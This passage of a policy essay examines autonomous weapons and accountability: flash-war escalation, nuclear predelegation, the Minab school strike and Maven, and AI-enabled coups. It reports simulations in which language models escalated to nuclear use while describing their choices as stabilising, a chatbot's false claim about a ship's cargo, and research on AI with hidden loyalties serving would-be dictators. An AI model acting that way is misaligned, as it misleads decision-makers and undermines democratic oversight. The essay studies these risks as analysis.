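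Castellanos-Jankiewicz is therefore right about enforcement, but Zaporizhzhia is a weak example of a gap in the law itself. A better example would be a carefully tested drone that crews sent against a real army depot, but that attacked a school bus for reasons nobody had foreseen. He wants a treaty to cover such cases, and Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (2026) noted in October that none yet did.

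### Compensation without proof of fault

Crootof proposes making states pay even when no one can be convicted. In *War Torts*, she argued that a state should be liable for serious violations of the law of war by its autonomous weapons, whether or not any person acted wilfully. In a 2022 article, she extended the idea to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks. The family of someone killed would have to show that the state's weapon caused the death, but would not have to show what an officer was thinking.

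States have already accepted liability without fault for satellites. Under a 1972 treaty, a country that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite causes on the ground. The Soviet Union paid Canada three million Canadian dollars in 1981 after a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada.

Liability can also make weapons safer, provided the payments are large enough. A state that cares only about money will add a safety feature when

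$$\Delta p \times L > C$$

where Δ*p* is the reduction in the chance of a death on each flight, *L* is the payment for a death and *C* is the cost of the feature per flight. Suppose a $300 sensor on a single-use drone cuts the chance of killing a bystander from 3% to 1%. It pays for itself only if a death costs the state more than $15,000. After the Kunduz attack, the United States paid about $6,000 for each person killed, and at that price the sensor saves $120 and is not worth buying. For the Vincennes victims, it agreed in 1996 to pay $300,000 for each wage-earner, without admitting legal liability. At that price, the same sensor saves $6,000.

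If liability without fault applied only to autonomous weapons, armies would have a financial reason to prefer weapons under human control, even where those weapons killed more civilians. Crootof's later version avoids this by covering every weapon. It would also cost much more, and states that expect to fight wars have little reason to agree to it.

Money does not meet Sparrow's demand for a person who can fairly answer for a death. *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* proposes holding people accountable even when no individual is at fault. That could be fair if the accountability is political, so that an official has to explain the death or resign. It would be unfair to imprison an officer who had done nothing wrong, and a rule that allowed this would close the responsibility gap by ignoring the reason for it, which is that nobody can fairly be blamed.

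Compensation also needs a state that can be made to pay. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN set up a commission that awarded $52.4 billion to about 1.5 million claimants. They had to prove that the invasion had caused their losses, but not that any particular attack was unlawful. The money came from Iraq's oil exports under UN Security Council resolutions, and Russia can veto such resolutions. European and other governments opened a register of damage for Ukraine in 2023, and more than 30 states signed a convention in December 2025 to create a claims commission. The families in Zaporizhzhia would not need to know who launched the drone or why it hit the wall. However, the convention did not settle where the money would come from.

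## Could autonomous defence start or widen a war without a political decision?

Military officers usually choose targets under rules that politicians have approved, but going to war is a political decision that constitutions reserve for people whom citizens can identify. In the United States, Congress has the power to declare war and the president commands the armed forces. In Germany, parliament decides whether the country is in a state of defence.

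Deciding on war also requires different judgments from approving a strike. An officer approving a strike can estimate the damage to the target and the danger to people nearby, while a leader deciding on war has to judge how the enemy and its allies will respond and how much the country is prepared to lose.

Armed forces generally let a commander who comes under attack fire back in self-defence without asking the government first. Under Germany's constitution, if an armed attack begins and the authorities cannot decide at once, the state of defence counts as having started with the attack. If machines return fire on both sides, two governments could end up in a war that neither chose.

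### How two automated defences could escalate

In a hypothetical case, two rival states, A and B, face each other across a strait 40 km wide. Both have authorised their defences to respond to attacks without human approval. False satellite signals send one of A's surveillance drones off course towards B's naval base.

1. B's air defence classifies the drone as an attacker and shoots it down.
2. A's system has permission to attack any radar that guides fire at A's forces. Ten seconds later, it launches a missile at B's radar.
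3. The missile takes about a minute to cross the strait, and kills three technicians. B's system has permission to destroy the launcher after any strike on B's territory, so it fires at the ship that launched the missile, which has 100 people aboard.
4. A's fleet defences classify this as the start of a general attack and fire at B's coastal batteries.

About three minutes have passed, and A's defence minister is only now learning that a drone is missing. Every launch followed a rule that people had approved, and each side's system was responding to what looked like an attack. According to The Forge, an Australian defence publication, one way automation can escalate a conflict is through errors that an opponent mistakes for deliberate acts.

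An article in Defense One (2015) called such a spiral a "flash war" and compared it to a price war on Amazon. In 2011, two booksellers were using software that set each one's price from the other's. One charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, and the other charged 1.2706 times. After *n* rounds, a book that started at price *P*₀ cost

$$P_n = P_0\,(0.9983 \times 1.2706)^n \approx P_0 \times 1.268^n$$

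A textbook about flies reached $23.7 million before anyone intervened. Neither program had malfunctioned, but together they raised the price by 27% every round.

Military exchanges similarly grow if each reply tends to be larger than the act that provoked it, and die out if replies tend to be smaller. Governments can influence this through the rules they set. If A's and B's systems had been allowed to shoot down only what entered their own country's airspace, the exchange would have ended with one lost drone.

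Requiring a person to approve strikes on the other side's territory can also stop escalation. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved strikes in response and then called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of a drone. An autonomous system permitted to attack the radar responsible might have struck before he heard about the shootdown.

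The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that without a way to halt all sides, a person in the loop may only delay escalation. In the strait, a minister who switched off A's defences while B's missiles were in the air could lose the ship. The minister would need B to stop too, but United Nations University warns that the usual chances for diplomacy disappear as the time between a machine's prediction and its action approaches zero.

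### The 2010 flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Lewis writes in *Flash War* that nearly $1 trillion in market value vanished in minutes and some Accenture shares sold for a cent. He blames high-speed trading programs for fighting each other, but US regulators found that the trouble began when an investment company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace that depended on trading volume and ignored the price. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

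An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, after which its price steadied and began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

The crash is good evidence that programs can interact to produce a collapse nobody intended. As an analogy, it understates the danger of war in one way, because rival states have no shared exchange that can pause both their forces, and deaths cannot be cancelled as trades can. But it also overstates the danger, because ships and missiles take far longer to move than trades take to execute, armies run out of ammunition, and most governments would want an accidental battle to end.

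A flash war is therefore most plausible where weapons act almost as fast as machines decide, as at very short range or in cyberspace. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a 2017 study of delegated authority, Feaver and Geers consider some automation inevitable in defending networks, but they expect an aggressive counterattack to need a lot of human planning. They also point out that defenders often do not know who attacked them. Many trails end at a hacked computer whose owner had nothing to do with the attack. If that computer is in a third country, an automatic counterattack could disable it and widen the conflict. The risk is much smaller when a defence only blocks traffic on its own network.

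### The always/never problem

Governments faced the same conflict between speed and political control when they built nuclear arsenals. Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, calls it the "always/never" problem because nuclear weapons must always work when leaders order their use and never go off by accident or without authorization. Feaver and Geers add a third requirement, that civilians control these weapons more tightly than any others.

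Making it more certain that weapons will launch when ordered often makes it less certain that they will never launch without an order. Suppose each of two launch officers has a 5% chance of failing to carry out a genuine order and a 1% chance of trying to launch without one.

| Launch rule | Chance that a genuine order fails | Chance of an unauthorised launch |
|---|---|---|
| Both officers must act | 9.75% | 0.01% |
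| Either officer can act alone | 0.25% | 1.99% |

These figures assume that the officers make mistakes independently, which they would not if both believed the same false report.

Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and Machine Learning as Risk Factors*, apply the always/never rule to the computers that connect sensors, leaders and weapons. Under this rule, authorised people must always be able to detect an attack and launch a response, and nobody else may ever launch. But even a system that met this standard could start a war if it gave an authorised person a false warning.

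### Eisenhower's secret delegation

In the 1950s, American planners feared that a surprise attack would kill the president before he could order a response. In 1956, President Eisenhower therefore authorised air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. In late 1959 he approved broader instructions for a few senior commanders, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Kennedy left the instructions in place, and Johnson renewed them in 1964.

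The delegation had limits. After an attack on the United States or its forces abroad, a commander had to make every effort to consult the president before using nuclear weapons, unless doing so would endanger the command. If Soviet forces attacked only American forces overseas, the commander could strike the attackers but not automatically the Soviet Union, according to a later release by the National Security Archive. A 1957 draft on the website The President and the Bomb limits use to the necessary weapons and military targets and requires an immediate report to the president. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) adds that the instructions listed the kinds of major attack that qualified, and that the authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a successor.

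These limits made commanders answerable to the president, but because they were all secret, the public could not use them to hold him to account. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that they had shown them to nobody else. Feaver and Geers note that presidential delegations should appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but that the nuclear ones never did. When Barry Goldwater raised the subject in the 1964 election campaign, Johnson denied that any such authority existed. Johnson's adviser McGeorge Bundy urged him to make a statement, but Johnson never corrected the record. Historians revealed the instructions' existence in the early 1980s, and the government released most of the text in 2001.

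Voters never heard officials' serious doubts about the instructions. In 1961, Bundy warned Kennedy that a commander who could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Defense Secretary Robert McNamara worried in 1963 that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, but he still recommended renewing the instructions a year later.

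Some of the secrecy was reasonable, since an enemy who knew the exact conditions could look for ways around them. Hiding the delegation itself is much harder to justify, because an enemy's knowledge of it might have helped to deter an attack. The problem is not unique to the United States. Narang (2019) argues in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* that every nuclear state gives up its exclusive ability to use the weapons at some point, and that the question is when.

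### Perimeter

The Soviet Union relied more on machinery. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) revealed a system, later known as Perimeter or the "Dead Hand", for retaliating after an attack had killed the leadership. In a crisis, the general staff would activate it by sending a radio station part of the codes that unlock the missiles. If the station's equipment then detected nuclear explosions nearby and lost contact with the general staff, it would transmit a launch order to special rockets up to 970 km away. These would fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting signals that fired the missiles without the local crews.

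Accounts differ on how much people would decide. Blair writes that a small team at the station only had to carry out mechanical procedures. David Hoffman interviewed Valery Yarynich, the officer who perfected the system. Hoffman writes in West Hawaii Today (2012) that duty officers in a bunker might have to decide whether to retaliate. If he is right, Perimeter was closer to Eisenhower's delegation than its nickname suggests, except that Eisenhower gave the authority to senior commanders and had arranged for them to be briefed.

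Perimeter could in principle have made war less likely, because leaders had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning if they were confident that their forces would retaliate even if the leadership was killed. But it could deter other countries only if they knew about it, and Yarynich told Hoffman that keeping it secret was utter stupidity. RAND treats a false signal in this system as one of three main routes to accidental nuclear war. When two analysts suggested in 2019 that the United States consider a similar system, *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) argued that the idea "should remain a dead issue".

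### The 1983 false alarm

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five missiles coming from the United States. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. According to RFE/RL, he thought five missiles were too few for a real attack, distrusted the new system and saw that ground radars were not confirming the launches. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the satellite's false detection.

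If Petrov had passed on the warning, the Soviet leadership might well have waited for more evidence, because the Soviet Union had organised its forces mainly to retaliate after an attack had landed. RFE/RL's claim that his superiors would have approved a counterattack is therefore doubtful. Petrov could not have launched anything himself.

His judgement still shows what useful human control looks like. He had several minutes, a second source of information and enough expertise to know what a real attack would probably involve. An officer might find it harder to disagree with an AI warning system that had been right for years. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that engineers would have to train such a system on simulated attacks, because there is no large collection of real ones.

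Petrov's decision embarrassed his superiors by exposing faults in the warning system. They denied him promotion and reassigned him, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. Fewer officers are likely to question a machine if their army treats them this way.

### Language models in simulated crises

Governments are beginning to use language models in defence and diplomacy, where they could influence the options that reach a leader. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 151 scenarios. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model advised a real nuclear-armed country and chose one of three options: not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The study put every version of each question to each model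 five times and collected about 380,000 answers in all.

In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers. The lowest rate came from ERNIE and the highest from GLM, both Chinese models. Every model chose actual use in less than 2% of answers. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

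The instability of the answers is more worrying for anyone who wants to use them, because an adviser who asks only once cannot detect it. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) found far more nuclear use when models played against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from it. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert, in 95% of games.

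All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation randomly made its chosen action more extreme. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This suggests time pressure might affect machines as well as people, although the games with deadlines also had different scenarios.

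Longer games give a model more chances to use nuclear weapons, but this explains only part of the gap between the two studies. If a model had a 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on each of 16 turns, roughly the average length of Payne's games, the chance of at least one use would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{16} \approx 0.28$$

Payne's rates are at least twice that. The models and options differed, but competition probably contributed to the higher rates, since each game had a winner and the models were responding to an opponent's escalation.

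*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of MBA students in four simulated crises, including one over Taiwan. Three of the crises had a second round, in which both the students and the models chose more severe actions than in the first. The models made the same choice as the students in 25–54% of first-round decisions but only 16–33% of second-round ones. The models explained their choices mainly in terms of stability and cooperation, even as they escalated, so a minister who read only the explanations could miss the escalation.

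Earlier studies had similar findings. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks (2026)* describes a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues that found initial escalation in all five models tested, with rare cases of nuclear use. Payne cites another 2024 study in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

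Simulations can show that a model gives inconsistent advice or becomes more aggressive under a deadline, and either is a good reason not to rely on it in a crisis. They cannot show how likely a real system is to start a war. The tested models had only the information in the scenario, and some have since been replaced by newer ones. Jensen and colleagues add that a system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the model alone. When they reran some escalation prompts with "None of the above" as an option, models selected it in 12 of 64 answers.

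These experiments also do not test the kind of exchange imagined in the strait, because air defence software need not use a language model. They are more relevant to leaders and their staff, and cep worries more about a person deciding alongside a model than about the simulations.

### Promises to keep humans in control

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees the agreement as evidence of a growing international consensus. Congress then added a provision to the US defence act for 2025 calling for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had made some form of this promise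 by August 2026, all except Israel and North Korea.

The promise of human control over a nuclear launch is valuable but narrow, because a president who orders a launch after software misreads a satellite image is still in control of the decision. An American policy document from 2022 went further, promising a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president as well as for carrying out the order. Neither promise covers a conventional clash that might lead to a nuclear crisis, and outsiders cannot easily check what software a nuclear command uses.

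*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. It would give governments a forum to share information about the systems they deploy. Under such an agreement, A and B might have settled how to treat a stray drone before the incident in the strait, but this would have helped only if both had written it into their systems' rules.

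### Can automated defence give leaders more time?

An automated defence can also prevent a war from widening. If it stops an attack, fewer people die and leaders have less reason to strike back at once. In April 2024, Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Israel and its partners shot down nearly all of them, and Israel waited five days before responding with a limited strike. People controlled much of that defence and the drones took hours to arrive, so the case is better evidence that interception prevents escalation than that autonomy does. Stopping faster missiles, however, might require machines to fire without waiting for human approval.

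Better detection could also give leaders more time to think. If software confirms or dismisses a missile warning in one minute instead of five, they gain four minutes. This helps only if they trust the software as much as its accuracy warrants, because too much trust could lead them to act on a false alarm and too little would waste the time gained.

A missile shield can make war more likely if it makes attacking first more attractive. Suppose A has 100 nuclear missiles and B's defences stop 90% of the missiles A launches. If A strikes first, ten get through. If B strikes first and destroys 80 of A's missiles, A can launch only 20, and two get through. Even if B built the shield only for protection, A has reason to fear a first strike and may be tempted to launch early in a crisis.

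The shield's effect therefore depends on what it protects. If A's automated defences protect its missiles, A can be more confident that it could retaliate, so its leaders can wait when a warning is uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that such confidence also makes states less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces. Protecting A's missiles gives B less reason to fear a first strike by A than protecting A's cities would, because A's population would still be exposed to B's retaliation.

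## What happens to political accountability at home?

Voters cannot approve each missile launch, so democracies control their armed forces through a chain of people. Voters elect a parliament, which funds the forces and questions ministers. Ministers instruct commanders, who instruct soldiers. In the United States, voters also elect the commander-in-chief. Information passes back up the chain so that voters can remove a government whose use of force they reject.

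### What delegation changes at each link

A soldier can question an order, refuse it if it is plainly illegal and tell a journalist about it afterwards, but weapon software does none of this unless its designers have provided for it. Automation also leaves fewer witnesses. If 20 people can do the targeting work of 2,000, as US Army exercises with Maven suggested, only a hundredth as many people can notice a mistake and report it.

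Commanders still give orders, but more of their orders set limits in advance. A commander can explain the choice of area and hours, but perhaps not why the system attacked one truck and not another. Ministers then have less to tell parliament and may be tempted to blame the software. Parliament can reject that excuse. The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits affair even though ministers had not personally selected the families.

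Parliaments can lose influence without any change in the law, because many rules on their approval of military action are based on the assumption that war puts soldiers in danger. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, US presidents must withdraw forces from "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress authorises them to stay. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not count as hostilities, partly because American forces faced little risk of casualties. In 2025 the Trump administration argued the same about its strikes on boats in the Caribbean, since it carried out most of them with drones from a safe distance. People controlled those drones, but the same argument would apply equally to autonomous weapons.

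Germany's 2005 law on military deployments requires parliament's approval when soldiers are involved in armed operations. A government might claim that the law doesn't cover an uncrewed machine sent abroad. Members of parliament could reply that the soldiers who launched it were involved. Parliament would probably do better to settle the point before a crisis.

Voters, to whom the government ultimately answers, judge a war mostly by what they learn about it, such as deaths, costs and news reports. Autonomous weapons may reduce deaths on the voters' own side, and secrecy can keep other information about the war from them.

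### The double black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, an American law professor and former White House lawyer, starts from the paradox that national security decisions are among the most consequential that governments make, yet the public usually learns least about them. In a podcast about the book, also called *The Double Black Box*, Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja (2025) describe government secrecy as an outer box and AI as a second box inside it. Someone who gets past the secrecy may still be unable to find out why the system did what it did.

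The people inside the outer box who are supposed to check the executive therefore have a harder job. *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of the book, explains that government lawyers struggle to trace the data used to train an algorithm, especially if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not know how much autonomy a weapon has, why it failed or whether analysts used AI to write an intelligence report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Many also have little desire to investigate, because both parties see AI as the key to competing with China.

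Deeks wants Congress to pass a framework law that restricts high-risk uses of AI in national security and bans AI from nuclear command and control. The executive would have to notify Congress of certain AI decisions, much as it now reports covert action and risky cyber operations, and a joint congressional committee would specialise in the subject. She also calls for "radical transparency" about the government's plans. The military would explain publicly why it uses AI in its decisions and how it will comply with international law, and perhaps how it tests its data and trains users to resist automation bias. An expert board would examine the material kept secret from the public.

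Patel supports more reporting but sees a serious difficulty. Officials can report a covert operation as a separate event, but software that supports a headquarters may run continuously. Congress would have to decide which of the software's outputs matter, and members may lack the expertise to judge them. Public explanations could also become boilerplate. The Pentagon's 2023 directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without defining "appropriate" or saying who decides what it means.

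The expert board would be vulnerable too, because the president it is meant to check could disable it. Deeks suggests the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, as a possible model. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed that board's three Democratic members, which left it without the quorum it needs to do much of its work.

Governments can disclose more about secret programmes than officials often suggest. Congress has required the government to review important opinions of its secret surveillance court for release, and Patel notes that the published versions, though partly blacked out, have shown the public how some programmes work and whether agencies obeyed the rules. She proposes similar treatment for the lists of high-impact AI systems that a 2024 presidential memorandum required agencies to compile. This would help members of parliament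 and journalists know which systems to ask about, though it would not explain any particular decision.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The death toll is still uncertain. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, report that Iranian officials put it above 175, and that an initial US military inquiry found within days that American forces were likely responsible.

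*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises the fullest account of what went wrong, which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review gave to Bloomberg. US databases had for years listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. But by 2017, builders seem to have finished the walls and separate entrances that divided the school from the base next door. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, playground markings and a football pitch. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

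An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, and the notes never reached the people who prepared the strike. Staff then entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

According to the same officials, some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on Maven. They expected it to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, though nobody has explained why. Work on target lists fell from hours to minutes, and the pace of the opening attack left less time for further checks.

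People who might have caught the mistake had also lost their jobs. The Pentagon had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike it added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these features had already caught some anomalies. Palantir's defence is reasonable as a description of what it had promised to supply, but the new features suggest that software could have helped if someone had asked for it earlier.

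Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), but neither man identified that person.

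### What Congress and the public have learned

The Pentagon has told Congress and the public very little. Some of its staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, according to Bloomberg's sources. In March more than 120 House Democrats asked what part Maven and other AI tools had played in choosing the site, and the Pentagon has given no public answer. Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified in May that the investigation was "complex" because the school stood on an active cruise missile base. He also told the House Armed Services Committee that the attack "correlated" with a US strike, according to *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026).

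In July more than two dozen senators demanded to see the findings within a week, and a Pentagon official answered that the inquiry was continuing. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN, reports that the military had also delayed a separate review of the intelligence. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the full report had been almost complete for months. The Pentagon had not released it by 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike.

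President Trump blamed Iran in March. In June he said that "mistakes are made", but that he did not think it was the United States. More recently he told Fox News that nobody would ever be able to say what happened.

A UN fact-finding mission disagreed. In September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that US forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target and had acted recklessly. The mission asked American officials for information and a meeting but received no reply. Its finding is not a conviction, and the Pentagon's unpublished evidence could in principle undermine its conclusions.

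### Harm from AI and harm that AI obscures

Nothing published so far shows that Maven mistook a school for a base. People had labelled the site as military long before the strike, and they might well have attacked it even if they had been working from a handwritten list.

Old data and a lost warning can cause a disaster without any AI. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had picked the wrong building while looking for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have revealed the error listed the embassy's old address. An intelligence officer had doubted the target and given a warning, but the attack went ahead.

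AI may still have contributed to the deaths in Minab even if it made no error. Staff had less reason to look for contradictions if they expected Maven to catch them, and the software made it possible to prepare more targets than people could check properly. But voters can blame identifiable officials for the administration's demand for an overwhelming opening attack and for the Pentagon's cuts to the staff who were supposed to protect civilians.

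Torpey also reports that a chatbot falsely told a special operations analyst that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran, and US forces nearly boarded the ship. Better records of schools would not have prevented this mistake, because the AI itself produced the falsehood.

AI can obscure the explanation for Minab because everyone involved can point to somebody else. Palantir points to the government's data, some military users were relying on Palantir's software, and Anthropic's chief executive does not know whether his company's model was used. An outsider cannot easily tell how much each contributed, but the Pentagon's investigators seem to have worked out most of the answer months ago. Minab is therefore much better evidence for the outer box, secrecy, than for the inner one.

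The American government was more forthcoming after the bombing in Belgrade. President Clinton apologised within days, and the director of the CIA explained the errors at a public congressional hearing within eleven weeks. A willing government could have done the same about Minab, whatever software it had used.

A notification rule triggered by harm might work better, and it would make Patel's worry about software that never stops running less important. Congress could require an unclassified account within 60 days of any strike that probably killed ten or more civilians, including the age of the intelligence and any part AI played in selecting the target. Such a rule would have required the Pentagon to report to Congress on Minab by the end of April, though it could still have missed the deadline.

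The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* argues that AI-assisted government decisions are legitimate only if they stay under identifiable human authority and people can challenge them. The paper covers government in general, including software that advises American courts on prisoners' risk of reoffending. A prisoner can at least appeal, even if the appeal is unlikely to succeed. The parents in Minab cannot vote in American elections or question a US cabinet secretary, so political accountability for their children's deaths depends on American citizens caring enough to demand it.

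Some evidence suggests that voters reacted to the war, though the election results cannot show how many were thinking of the Minab strike. O'Connor reports that Trump and Vice President Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's defeats in the elections of 3 November. The Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. They are preparing to investigate Palantir's government contracts, according to *Palantir Hires Former Democratic Senator and Braces for Political Backlash* (Yildirim, 2026). As the majority, they will be able to issue subpoenas instead of writing letters.

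### Do soldiers' lives restrain rulers?

Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens who have to fight and pay for a war will hesitate to begin one. Johannes Thumfart, a political theorist who writes about democracy and military AI, adds that democracies have drawn strength from their citizens' willingness to fight. Democracies could raise mass armies, and cheap, accurate muskets once helped ordinary people break the feudal elites' control of armed force. Fully autonomous armies, which Thumfart treats as a hypothetical extreme, would not need citizens to be willing to fight. He points out that such armies require no motivation and do not disobey when a war lacks legitimacy.

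Research on public opinion gives Kant some support. In the 1970s the political scientist John Mueller studied American polls from the wars in Korea and Vietnam. He found that support fell by about 15 percentage points each time total American casualties rose tenfold, which gives

$$S = S_0 - 15 \log_{10}\frac{C}{C_0}$$

where *S*₀ is support when casualties stand at *C*₀. Suppose a war has caused 10,000 casualties and 40% of voters still support it. If machines had spared nine-tenths of those soldiers, the formula would put support at 55%, enough to turn a minority into a majority. The real effect may be smaller, because casualties and time rose together and people may simply have tired of the wars. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler later found that Americans would tolerate considerable losses if they expected to win.

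Experiments separate the causes better. James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke asked Americans about hypothetical missions that differed in the forces used and the likely harm. They found that using drones instead of ground troops can make people more willing to support force, but that the effect depends on other factors, including the mission's purpose. Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky found that support for war drops when people expect conscription. Voters therefore seem to care who bears the risk, but casualties don't seem to be the only restraint on a government. The war in Iran became unpopular even though AI did much of the targeting.

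It is also unpleasant to rely on soldiers' deaths to keep politicians careful. A government that could protect its troops but chose not to, to keep the public cautious about war, would struggle to justify this to their families. Fear of casualties can also prevent a justified intervention. After 18 American soldiers died in Mogadishu in October 1993, the United States was very reluctant to act against the genocide in Rwanda six months later. Thumfart notes that autonomous weapons could reduce losses in humanitarian interventions, but could make attacks more tempting for the same reason.

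### Machines that obey a small group

Soldiers can also restrain a ruler by refusing to act against their own country's institutions. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Members of parliament still got inside and voted 190–0 to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later, it said citizens' resistance and the passive conduct of soldiers and police had made the vote possible.

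Suppose a plot needs 50 units, and each has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{50} \approx 0.92$$

If all 50 units are machines running the same software, they will probably all obey or all refuse, so the chance of any refusal is only 5%. The calculation overstates the advantage of human armies, because soldiers are influenced by what others do, and one refusal may not be enough to stop an operation. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and the army cleared Tiananmen Square anyway.

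In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove a would-be dictator's need for other people's cooperation. They worry about systems built to be loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the strongest AI. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues raise the related concern that a group inside an AI company might use powerful models internally to build up power undetected and then disrupt democratic institutions.

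Nobody could carry out a coup using only the machines that armies have now. Drones and ground robots still need people to load, repair and transport them, and most need people to operate them. But governments buy weapons that stay in use for decades, and it would be unwise to wait until the machines no longer need people before deciding whose orders they will take.

One safeguard is to build machines that refuse illegal orders. Thumfart takes this idea seriously because human control protects people only if the humans are free to disobey, and an officer in a dictatorship may not be. He therefore thinks "meaningful human control" is too broad a standard, since it ignores the political system around the person in control. But whoever controls the software updates can remove the restraint, and a machine that misjudges the law might refuse a lawful order from an elected government. Requiring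 separate institutions to approve any change to the restraint, or any use of armed machines inside the country, would address the first problem without relying on the machine to decide what is lawful.

Thumfart's broader proposal, the "democratic offset", calls for democracies to turn open debate and citizens' participation into military advantages over authoritarian states. Debate can expose mistaken assumptions, and citizens can help with civilian drones and open-source intelligence. An outsider who checked Google Maps could have told the Pentagon about the school in Minab. But targeting staff cannot publish their lists for public comment, so this kind of help works best on records that do not reveal a planned attack, such as maps of schools and hospitals.

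### The democratic case for delegation

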